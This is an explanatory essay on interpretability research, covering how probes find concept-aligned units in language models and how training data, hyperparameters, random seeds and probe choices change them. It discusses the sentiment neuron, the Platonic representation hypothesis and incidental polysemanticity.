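# How training-set size and hyperparameters change the concept-aligned units that probes find in language models

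## Units, probes and training runs

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It does this by computing thousands of intermediate numbers, some of which rise and fall with a concept people recognise, such as the sentiment of a review or the grammatical number of a noun. Researchers look for these numbers with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the model's internal state. When researchers retrain the model with more text, different settings or just a different random start, the probe may pick out different numbers, or none. The model may have gained or lost the concept, or may only represent it in a different place, and researchers often can't tell which from a single probing score.

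### Predicting text

Training starts from a large body of text cut into tokens, which can be single bytes or pieces of words. The model takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that did come next. An optimisation algorithm shifts the model's weights slightly to lower this error, averaged over a batch of text, and repeats the step many thousands of times. BERT, a Google model that appears in many probing studies, learns a variant of the task in which it fills in hidden words from the context on both sides.

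The average error is the prediction loss, measured in bits per byte when the logarithms are base 2 and the average is taken over bytes. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reached 1.12 bits per byte with a model of Amazon product reviews. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.46 on the correct byte, whereas guessing evenly among the 256 possible bytes would give a loss of 8 bits per byte. The training signal has no labels for sentiment or grammar. If the model comes to track such a concept, it does so because the concept helps with prediction, or as a by-product of something else that helps.

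The intermediate numbers are the model's hidden activations. In the recurrent network that Radford and colleagues trained, they form a running summary of the text so far, a list of 4,096 numbers that the network updates after every byte. Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes the two places in a transformer where researchers usually look. One is the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. The other is inside each layer, in a sub-network that multiplies the vector by a weight matrix and then applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number.

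A unit is one coordinate of any of these vectors. Papers often call it a neuron. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) uses that word for any single dimension of a representation, which gives the base version of BERT 9,984 neurons, 768 in each of 13 layers. A direction is a weighted combination of units, so a single unit is a direction with all the weight on one coordinate. A concept can be encoded along a direction even if no single unit encodes it. A unit counts as concept-aligned when its activation alone predicts a human-labelled concept well above a stated baseline.

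### Fitting a probe

A researcher first freezes the trained model, so that its weights no longer change. She then runs labelled examples through it, say reviews marked positive or negative, and records the activation vector h for each one. With text this already involves a choice, since every token has its own vector. Radford and colleagues took the state after the last byte of the review, while Gurnee and colleagues average over all the tokens of a passage for some concepts. On the recorded vectors the researcher fits a logistic regression:

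p(positive) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Fitting the probe means choosing one weight per unit (the vector w) and an offset b that make the observed labels as probable as possible. The probe's score is its accuracy on examples not used for fitting.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the word "probe" for such classifiers in image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe does not affect the model it measures, and because fitting it is a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. They also warned that a probe's score does not measure how much information a layer contains. A later layer can never contain more information about the input than the layer before it, yet probes on later layers in their networks scored better, because those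 layers had put the information into a form that a linear classifier can use.

Probes differ in how many units they may use. A full probe may put weight on all of them, so it searches for the best direction anywhere in the space. A sparse probe has to make do with few, and there are two common ways to enforce this. An L1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute weights, times a constant λ₁, to the quantity that the fit minimises, and this drives many weights to exactly zero. Durrani and colleagues combine it with an L2 penalty on the squared weights:

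loss = −Σ log P(label | word) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

Here θ stands for all the probe's weights. The L1 term favours a few focused units, and the L2 term lets groups of related units share the weight. Durrani and colleagues then ranked the units by weight and refitted a probe on the top-ranked ones. For part-of-speech tagging in BERT, a probe on 400 of the 9,984 units reached 95.86% accuracy, compared with 96.04% using all of them.

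The other way is to limit the probe to k units. Testing every possible set quickly becomes impractical, because 4,096 units already form about 8.4 million pairs. Gurnee and colleagues first discard units whose average activation hardly differs between the two classes. For small k, they then solve the selection problem exactly. For larger k, they repeatedly remove the weakest units and refit the probe. With k = 1, the result is a single-unit probe, which applies a threshold to one unit's activation. On film reviews, Radford and colleagues reached 92.30% accuracy with a threshold on one "sentiment unit" and 92.88% with all 4,096 units.

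### What can differ between two results

If the best unit for a concept scores 92% in one model and 70% in another, the gap may come from differences in the amount of training text, the hyperparameters, the training seed or the probe.

Training-set size is the amount of distinct text available for training, while the number of tokens seen is the amount of text the model processes, counting repetitions. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) relates the two as D = RU, where a run that makes R passes over U unique tokens sees D tokens in total. Measured by prediction loss, a token in the second pass is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens falls to half that of fresh ones after about four to five passes in runs of up to 20 training tokens per model parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. The order of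 the data also matters, since replaying chunks consecutively raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte even with all counts equal. Chai and Xiong did not study units, so their results don't show how repetition affects a sentiment unit, for example. Claims about "more data" still need to distinguish training-set size from tokens seen. Doubling the distinct text and passing over it once also doubles the number of tokens seen and, at a given batch size, the number of weight updates. If the number of tokens seen is held fixed instead, the smaller training set must be repeated more, so the two experiments could give different results.

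Hyperparameters are settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate, batch size, optimiser, weight decay and network width. Radford and colleagues trained a single layer of 4,096 units on batches of 128 text sequences, each 256 bytes long, with a learning rate that started at 0.0005 and fell linearly to zero. Most hyperparameters also affect how well the model predicts, so a unit that appears under one learning rate but not another may result from lower prediction loss rather than directly from the learning rate.

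The training seed is the number that fixes a run's random elements, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the data. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained BERT 25 times with different seeds to separate claims about one trained model, which they call the artifact, from claims about the procedure that produced it. A finding from one run supports only claims about that run's model. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did the same for models that predict the next token, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In their runs, the software shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length, so changing the seed also changes where documents are cut and joined.

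Chance also affects comparisons between settings such as network width. A wider network has more initial weights than a narrower one, so the two cannot start from the same point even if they use the same seed. One run per setting is therefore not enough to distinguish the effect of the setting from chance variation between runs.

The last source of difference is the probe and its labelled data, which lie outside the model. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes a probing score as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), a function of the probe g, the model f, the model's training data D_O and the probe's labelled training data D_P. The model's hyperparameters and training seed have no separate symbols and are treated as part of f. Both g and D_P can change while the model stays the same. The score can also change with the probe seed, which sets the split of the labelled data or the probe's starting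 weights, so a study needs to distinguish this seed from the training seed. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) points out that a larger probe needs more labelled data and may learn the task by itself, in which case a high score reflects the probe more than the model. Selectivity addresses this problem by subtracting the probe's accuracy on arbitrary labels from its accuracy on the real ones, and codelength does so by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations.

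### Information and alignment: a worked example

The best unit's score can change greatly even when the probe, the labels and the model's predictions stay the same, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a concept c takes the values +1 and −1 equally often, and one unit encodes it with activation h₁ = c + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5. A threshold at zero misclassifies c only when the noise exceeds 1, or two standard deviations, in the wrong direction. The accuracy is therefore Φ(2), or about 97.7%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

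Now add a second unit h₂ that contains only noise of the same size, and rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and u₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2

Each new unit carries the concept at strength 1/√2, about 0.71. The noise in u₁ is still independent of the noise in u₂, and each has standard deviation 0.5 as before. A threshold on either unit now scores Φ(0.71/0.5), about 92.1%. If the concept is spread over m units in the same way, its strength in each is 1/√m, and a probe on any one unit scores Φ(2/√m).

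| Units that share the concept | Strength in each unit | Best single-unit probe | Best full probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 69.1% | 97.7% |

The last column stays constant because a full probe can undo the rotation. It adds the m units together and divides by √m, which restores the concept to strength 1 and leaves the noise at 0.5. *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (Fang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) gives the lowest possible error rate for two Gaussian classes of equal frequency and equal covariance as Φ(−Δ/2), where Δ is the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Here Δ = 2/0.5 = 4 for every rotation, so the probe's error rate of Φ(−2), about 2.3%, is the lowest any rule can achieve.

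A researcher who recorded only the best unit would see its accuracy fall from 97.7% to 69.1%, where chance is 50%, and might report that the model had lost the concept even though it had lost nothing. Similarly, if the best unit's score rises after training on more text, the training may only have gathered an already present concept into one unit. A change in the best unit's score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a change in what the model encodes, and only a full-probe score alongside it can help distinguish the two.

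The full probe's constant 97.7% in this idealised example assumes that the researcher knows the class means and the noise exactly. With a limited number of labels, she has to estimate them. Fang and colleagues cite a result for one sparse method in which the error above the ideal rate scales as s·log(p)/n, for n labelled examples, p units and s units that carry weight in the best rule. Increasing s from one to sixteen multiplies that term by sixteen. With few labels, a full probe's score may therefore also fall somewhat when a concept spreads across more units, even though the units together still carry all the information.

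Real networks can rotate their concepts freely in some places but not in others. If the next step in the network is a matrix multiplication, its weights can compensate for any rotation, so the network's output and prediction loss stay the same. A non-linear function that acts on each unit separately removes this freedom. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expect individually meaningful units inside the layers, just after the non-linearity, and see little reason to expect them in the residual stream. Radford and colleagues suggested something similar for their recurrent network, whose gates also operate unit by unit. Anywhere in a network, swapping two units along with all their connections leaves its behaviour unchanged. Unit 17 in one training run therefore has no reason to correspond to unit 17 in another, and a comparison between runs has to match units by what they respond to.

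### The question and three views of it

Concept-aligned units may vary between models because of training text and hyperparameters, chance in the training run, or the probe, and the question is how much each contributes. If scale produces the units, models with enough text, capacity and computation should come to contain them, as Radford and colleagues proposed for sentiment. If chance decides which units appear, two runs with identical data and settings may encode a concept equally well while only one has a unit for it. If the probe creates much of the difference, a gap between two models may shrink or vanish when a researcher changes the classifier or its labelled data without changing either model.

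## The view that enough text and capacity produce concept units

The argument for this view is that training a model to lower prediction loss should favour activations that encode useful concepts, such as sentiment. After "the strap broke after two days", for example, a model will predict the rest of the review better if its activations encode the reviewer's unhappiness. Radford and colleagues suspected that earlier sentence models encoded sentiment poorly because the models were too small and their training text, a corpus of books, had little in common with reviews. They called this "representational underfitting". If they were right, a larger model trained on enough relevant text should encode sentiment well. On this view, the concept should also be found in a single unit.

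### Earlier signs in small networks

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. They focused on the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network in which gates control what each memory cell keeps, overwrites and outputs. In their best LSTMs, some cells followed recognisable patterns. One cell tracked line length, starting high on each new line and decaying as the line went on. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the brackets after an "if". The training procedure could directly pick up dependencies of at most 100 characters, yet the quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230. Karpathy and colleagues hypothesised that such cells first form on short patterns and then generalise to longer ones.

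The two texts had only about 3.3 and 6.2 million characters. Radford and colleagues later used roughly 6,000 times as much text as the larger one, so a unit for quotation marks evidently needs far less text than they had. A claim that a model had enough text therefore has to specify the concept. Karpathy and colleagues also compared more than sixty networks of different types, depths and sizes, which came close to testing the role of capacity. However, they only illustrated cells from the best networks, by colouring text according to the cell's activation, and gave no accuracy for any cell. Their results don't show whether smaller networks had fewer such cells.

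### The sentiment unit

Radford and colleagues trained a multiplicative LSTM with one layer of 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews from 1996 to 2014, about 38 billion bytes of text. In this type of LSTM, the current byte also changes how the network transforms its previous state. The model made one pass over the text in one million weight updates of 32,768 bytes each and reached 1.12 bits per byte. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), which announced the result, reports a speed of 12,500 characters per second on four graphics cards. At that speed, a million updates take about 30 days.

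The researchers fitted probes on several labelled datasets to measure the quality of the whole representation, not to find a single unit. They chose an L1 penalty because it worked better than an L2 penalty when labels were scarce. This makes sense if most of the probe's inputs are irrelevant to the task, as is likely when the model was trained to predict text rather than classify it. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, the probe reached 91.8%, compared with 90.2% for the best earlier system, an ensemble of 30 models. With 11 labelled sentences, it matched a neural network trained on all 6,920.

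When Radford and colleagues fitted these probes, they noticed that the L1 penalty left surprisingly few units in use. They compared how much each unit contributed on different datasets and found one that corresponded directly to sentiment. Its final activations on IMDB film reviews formed two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A simple threshold on this unit classified the reviews with 92.30% accuracy, slightly above the 91.87% of a strong supervised method based on word sequences. A probe on all the units gained only 0.58 points more, so they concluded that this one unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the model retained.

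A unit can have a high probing score even if the model doesn't use it to predict text. To test whether the model uses the unit, Radford and colleagues had it generate reviews while they held the unit at +1 or −1 at every step. At +1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced "A waste of time and money." This is direct evidence that the unit influences the output, but the strength of the influence is unclear because they printed about a dozen random samples and did not count how often the setting worked. One of the −1 samples opens with "Great little item". They also reported no comparison with other units held fixed.

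Radford and colleagues offered two tentative explanations for the sentiment unit. Sentiment probably helps a great deal in predicting a review, which would explain why a capable model encodes it. The network's gates act on each unit separately, which may explain why a single unit came to encode the concept. A small LSTM has the same kind of gates, so the second explanation does not depend on scale.

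### What the experiment varied

The abstract of the 2017 paper makes the result conditional on "sufficient amounts of capacity, training data, and compute time". OpenAI went further and said it believed the phenomenon is a general property of certain large networks that predict the next step of their input. Neither text specifies how much would be sufficient. If a small model had no sentiment unit, one could always reply that it had too little capacity, and without a stated threshold no observation could contradict that reply.

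The paper analyses one large model. Radford and colleagues trained smaller candidates on the same reviews, but used them to choose an architecture by its prediction performance and did not report whether any had a sentiment unit. They ran no experiment on training-set size, so the unit might have appeared after a tenth of the reviews or only near the end. Even tracking the unit during training could not have separated the effects of training-set size, tokens seen and the number of weight updates, because the model went through the text only once.

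The paper plots accuracy on SST against the number of labelled examples, based on 100 runs, with a band from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Each run refits the probe on the output of the same frozen language model, so the runs measure how much the result depends on the labelled examples. They don't repeat the language model's training, so they don't test whether a second model would have the unit.

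The paper does document that the probe's results depend on the kind of text it is tested on. The probe beat earlier methods by about four to five percentage points on two sets of short reviews, one of films and one of products. It had no noticeable advantage on a test of whether sentences are subjective or objective, or on a test of opinion polarity in phrases. It did poorly on SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs that people rated for how closely related they are in meaning. Its predictions correlated with those ratings at 0.792, compared with 0.858 for a model trained on books. SICK consists of descriptions of images and videos, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish", which have little in common with product reviews.

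The evidence from Yelp business reviews is harder to interpret. Accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples and rose by only a little over one percentage point as the labelled set grew by four orders of magnitude. The final 95.22% was slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier on frequent word sequences. Radford and colleagues called this a "capacity ceiling" and gave three reasons for it: product reviews rarely mention hospitality or atmosphere, a byte-level model gives too much weight to the last few sentences of a long document, and a linear probe on fixed activations eventually stops improving. Only the first reason concerns the training text, and the experiment did not isolate its effect. Together, these results suggest that a model needs text in which the concept matters, but they don't show that more text of the same kind would have produced more concept-aligned units.

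### Removing the sentiment unit

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, directly tested the conclusion that one unit held nearly everything about sentiment. They took the released weights of the original model and fitted classifiers to all units, to the sentiment unit alone, and to all units except that one. Their figures differ slightly from the original ones because they used new random splits of the labelled data.

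| Units available to the classifier | SST | Short film reviews (MR) | Product reviews (CR) | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and on SST accuracy rose by 0.11. The unit alone came within a point of the full set on IMDB, the dataset on which the original claim was based, but fell about three points short on the other three datasets.

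Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 100 units at random, fitted a classifier to them on SST, and repeated this 1,000 times. Most of these classifiers did better than the sentiment unit, whose score lay in the lower tail of the distribution. But 100 units can classify well together even if each is very weak, so this result is less damaging than it sounds. In the Gaussian model from the worked example above, the sentiment unit's accuracy of 88.52% corresponds to Φ(1.20), a signal 1.2 times as large as the noise. If 100 units have independent noise and the same signal-to-noise ratio r, their best combination has the ratio r√100 = 10r. Each unit therefore needs only r = 0.12, or an accuracy of Φ(0.12), about 55%, for the hundred to match the sentiment unit. Real units have correlated noise, so the exact figure will differ, but a weak sentiment signal in many units would be enough.

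The experiment shows that a classifier does not need the sentiment unit. The original reasoning had a gap because one unit can score almost as well as all of them together even when the other units hold the same information, as they did here. The unit alone still reaches 85% to 91% accuracy, so it remains a concept-aligned unit. The experiment does not refute the unit's role inside the model, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the classifier's inputs. The other units could still receive information from it while the network read a review.

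They also questioned which concept the activations encode. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all final activations fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. A classifier that used activations averaged over the whole sentence stayed at about 89%. The final state evidently reflects the sentiment of the latest words more than that of the whole text. Radford and colleagues had described the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment.

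Donnelly and Roegiest supported the original finding on one point when they retrained the model and again found a strongly predictive unit. The unit had the opposite sign, as in NVIDIA researchers' own retraining, but the sign does not matter because reversing a cell's sign along with the weights that feed it and read from it leaves an LSTM's behaviour unchanged. Finding such a unit again makes it less likely that the first was a fluke. But the retraining was meant to reproduce the original model, so it does not show what happens with less text.

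### The universality hypothesis

If scale and data produce a sentiment unit in one model, they might produce similar units in all sufficiently good models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed a more general version of this idea for neural networks, with examples from image recognition. It claimed that networks consist of meaningful features, that weights connect these features into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". It called the last claim universality and described all three as deliberately speculative.

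Their account of individual features suggests why universality might hold. They found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully, and later layers combine these into detectors of circles and spirals. Other features detect boundaries between coarse and fine texture, which helps to locate the edges of objects against a blurred background. If such features are useful because of what images are like, training would tend to produce them in any network that learns to recognise images well. The same reasoning would apply to language-model features for sentiment in reviews or grammatical number in English.

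Olah and colleagues, however, defined a feature as a direction, which need not coincide with a unit. They described a unit in the vision network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they could find no element common to all three. They suggested that networks spread features over several units to fit more features than they have units. If so, greater capacity could produce more concept units, because a wider network would have less need to share units between concepts. But a wider network might instead represent more concepts and share its units just as much as before. The hypothesis could therefore be true of directions even if the number of concept-aligned units does not grow with scale.

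### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the most developed argument for convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks with different objectives, data and even types of input converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, with images and text as the shadows on the wall.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. First, every additional example or task is a constraint, and the more constraints there are, the fewer representations satisfy them all. Second, a larger model can express more functions, so its training is more likely to find the best representation if one exists. Third, although a large model could also fit the same data in many complicated ways, deep networks are biased towards simple solutions, and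 the paper predicts that this bias grows stronger with size. Of the arguments in this literature, the one about constraints comes closest to explaining why more text should matter.

To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each model treats as similar. They define the kernel of a representation f as the table of inner products

K(a, b) = f(a)·f(b)

for all pairs of inputs a and b. For each input they list the k nearest neighbours according to each model, take the fraction that the two lists share, and average it over all inputs. Among 78 vision models, those that performed better on other tasks were also more similar to one another. To compare language models with vision models, they used captions and the matching images from Wikipedia, and found that better language models agreed more with vision models. The agreement reached only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect.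 With k = 10, this means that the lists shared 1.6 of 10 neighbours on average, against about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

They also prove convergence for an idealised case. Suppose a model learns to judge whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data, its kernel approaches

K(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant,

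where the probabilities describe how often observations occur together. If images and text each record every event in the world without loss, the co-occurrence probabilities are the same for both, and so are the kernels. Real captions leave out much of what an image shows, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not cover such cases.

Even a perfect match of kernels would not imply shared units. If R is any rotation of the activation space, then

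(Rf(a))·(Rf(b)) = f(a)·f(b),

so two models can have identical kernels while a concept lies in one unit of the first model and is spread over sixteen units of the second, as in the worked example above. A formal version of the hypothesis in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) makes this freedom explicit, because it claims convergence only "up to some transform". An argument for shared units therefore needs a further premise, for instance that the gates or other unit-by-unit functions favour one unit per concept.

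### Replies to the Platonic hypothesis

Much of the debate since 2025 has been about whether agreement really rises with scale. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) supported the hypothesis with evidence that vision and language models share semantic structure that reflects human judgements. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) objected that measures of overall similarity don't show where alignment fails, for example on whether a brown dog is chasing a red ball or a blue one.

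*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that size alone can raise similarity scores. For measures that compare the overall geometry of two representations, the score expected between unrelated models grows with d/n, the number of units divided by the number of inputs. Depth also raises scores, because researchers usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, and the maximum of many chance scores is higher than that of a few. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. With this correction, the correlation between similarity and language-model performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear centred kernel alignment, a common measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for the overlap of nearest neighbours.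 They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but found little evidence that overall geometry converges. A search for the best single unit carries a similar risk, since a model with 4,096 units has more chances of a match by luck than one with 512.

The agreement on neighbours may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, pointed out that with only 1,024 images, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the set to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for k = 10. The overlap remained stable when k grew in proportion to the set, so the models agreed on broad categories but not on fine distinctions. They also found that recent language models did not continue the original trend on reasoning benchmarks. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues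 (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered a trend with cleaner and more detailed captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement with a vision model and scores on a general-knowledge test was 0.66 with these captions, compared with 0.46 with the original Wikipedia captions. Agreement did not correlate significantly with performance in mathematics.

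Some critics doubt that scale could complete the convergence. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, report that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data and so expect it to persist at any scale. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, object that the hypothesis claims one of the strongest forms of agreement, while its evidence, neighbour overlap, measures one of the weakest. Other objections are philosophical. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but argues that the appeal to an underlying reality is unmotivated, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the hypothesis may mistake spurious correlation for representation.

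For concept-aligned units in language models, agreement between language models matters more than agreement between text and images, and even the critics report high agreement between language models. Koepke and colleagues compared six language models on detailed captions of images from the same category. The models' rankings of which captions were most alike correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, even across model families. On Wikipedia captions, Herbst and colleagues found a neighbour overlap of about 0.5 between a text-generating model and a text-embedding model, compared with a maximum of 0.143 between a language model and a vision model. Large language models seem to arrange text in similar ways, but they also train on overlapping text from the internet, so these comparisons don't show how much of the similarity comes from scale and how much from shared data.

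## The view that chance in training decides which units appear

Two training runs can produce models that arrange text in nearly the same way but encode a concept in different units. On this view, the training text and the prediction task largely determine what a model has to represent, while the initial weights and the order of the data determine which units represent it. Because of how networks are built, many different sets of weights give equally good predictions, and training often favors none of them over the others.

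### Swapping two units

Take a layer of two units that reads a number x and produces one output:

f(x) = v₁·g(w₁x) + v₂·g(w₂x)

Suppose two units have incoming weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −2 and outgoing weights v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 5. Each unit applies the ReLU function g, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. When the input x is 2, the units' activations are 6 and 0, and the output is 6. When x is −1, the activations are 0 and 2, and the output is 10.

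Exchanging the two units' weights gives w₁ = −2, v₁ = 5, w₂ = 3 and v₂ = 1. This only switches the order of the two terms in the sum, so the output is the same for every x. But unit 2 now responds to positive inputs, as unit 1 did before.

A layer of n units has n! such orderings, which for 650 units is more than 10^1500. Standard initialisation draws the weights of all units in a layer from the same distribution, so a run is equally likely to start from any ordering. If one of the 650 units encodes grammatical number in each of two independent runs, the chance that it has the same index in both is 1 in 650. The size of an activation is just as arbitrary in a ReLU layer, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged.

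However, swapping units only changes their labels, so a model with a number unit still has one afterwards. Chance can decide whether a concept has a unit at all only if the concept can lie along a direction that matches no single unit.

### Why some layers favour single units

Purely linear layers allow this because the next layer's weights can compensate for any rotation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) shows this for two layers with weights W₁ and W₂ and a rotation O:

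(W₂O⁻¹)(OW₁)x = W₂W₁x

A ReLU between the two layers removes this freedom, because rotating the activations before it and rotating them back afterwards can change the result. For example, the ReLU turns activations of (1, −1) into (1, 0). If they are first rotated anticlockwise by 45 degrees, they become (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). This is why Gurnee and colleagues expect meaningful units just after a function like ReLU.

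The gates of an LSTM have a similar effect. At each step, the network updates its memory cells by the rule

C_t = f_t ∘ C_{t−1} + i_t ∘ C̃_t

where C̃_t is the proposed new content, f_t is the forget gate, i_t is the input gate, and ∘ multiplies unit by unit. To remember that a subject was plural while reading another noun, a cell needs a forget gate near 1 and an input gate near 0. If the network spread this information over sixteen cells, all sixteen would have to hold their contents for the same stretch of text and could store little else in the meantime. Using one cell is cheaper, but any cell in the layer would do.

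Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested both halves of this argument on image-recognition networks. They took a trained network with 92% accuracy, randomly rotated the activations of one layer before its non-linear function, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. They repeated this for each later layer in turn. Retraining could not undo the rotations. Accuracy fell about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained, so the choice of axes matters in such layers.

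They also trained pairs of networks from different initial weights and searched for the one-to-one matching of units with the highest overall correlation. The match hardly improved as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. This counts against the idea that greater capacity alone makes runs converge on the same units, at least for images. The match did improve when both networks shared the same first two blocks of layers, already trained and frozen, which suggests that runs diverge partly because their early layers differ.

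*ARO* (2026) describes how a transformer's residual stream can be rotated while leaving the model's output exactly the same, as long as every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream rotates with it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers trained from different seeds compute the same function up to such a rotation. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reports preferred axes in the attention and feedforward branches but not in the residual stream. However, *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that some emerge in the residual stream in practice and attributes them to the optimiser Adam. If chance in training mainly affects the rotation, the results of single-unit probes should vary more between runs in the residual stream than inside the feedforward layers.

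### Competition for units

Two concepts may end up in the same unit even where single units are favoured. This must happen when concepts outnumber units and each concept occupies a single unit. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) cites earlier work on small models in which concepts of similar importance were more likely to share a unit. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues showed that chance can cause sharing even when there are enough units for every concept. They called this incidental polysemanticity.

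The preliminary report *Incidental polysemanticity* derives the effect in a small network that has to reproduce its input. Each of n concepts has its own input, and each example contains exactly one concept. The network has m hidden units, with m at least as large as n. It encodes and decodes concept i with the same vector of m weights, Wᵢ. When concept i is present, output j equals ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ). Perfect reconstruction requires every Wᵢ to have length 1 and Wᵢ·Wⱼ to be zero or negative for any two different concepts.

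A network can meet these conditions by giving each concept its own unit. It can also give two concepts the same unit, one with weight +1 and the other with weight −1. Their product is then −1, which the ReLU turns into zero, so sharing causes no error. Training minimises

L = Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁ ]

The first term rewards encodings of length 1, and the second penalises concepts that interfere with each other. The third is an L1 penalty, which pushes all weights towards zero with equal force. While interference is weak, the weight of concept i on unit k changes at the rate (leaving out a constant factor)

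d|Wᵢₖ|/dt = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)·|Wᵢₖ| − λ

The first part grows with the weight and the second does not, so weights above the threshold λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) grow and weights below it shrink. With λ = 0.01 and ‖Wᵢ‖² = 0.8, the threshold is 0.05, so a weight of 0.06 grows while one of 0.04 shrinks. As Wᵢ approaches length 1, the threshold rises and removes more weights until only one is left. That weight most likely belongs to the unit that had the largest weight at initialisation, even if the difference was tiny.

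Two concepts have their largest initial weight on the same unit with probability 1/m. In half of these cases, the weights have the same sign, so the concepts interfere and at least one of them loses the unit. In the other half, the signs are opposite and nothing drives the concepts apart. With n(n−1)/2 pairs of concepts, the expected number of shared units is about

n²/2 × 1/(2m) = n²/(4m)

For 256 concepts, the formula predicts 64 shared units in a network of 256 units and 4 in a network of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range, and their results followed the formula closely. Adding units therefore reduces accidental sharing only slowly, and a network would need about 16,000 units to bring the expected number of shared units down to one.

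The derivation depends on strong assumptions. Developers rarely use an L1 penalty on activations, as Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge, although their published version shows that noise in the units can have the same effect. A reader of the preliminary report objected that the concepts in the derivation never occur together, so a shared unit never has to represent both at once. The reader expected sharing to fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if the concepts did occur together. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that this was plausible and worth testing, but replied that most unrelated concepts rarely occur together in practice. The mechanism is therefore more plausible for narrow concepts, such as two unrelated product names, than for sentiment and grammatical number, which occur together in almost every review.

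The model also supports only a limited role for chance. Each concept still tends to end up in one unit, but chance decides which unit that is and whether another concept shares it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a unit's responses to several concepts fit either chance or a lack of space as the explanation, so a researcher who finds a mixed unit in a trained model can't easily tell which one caused the mixing.

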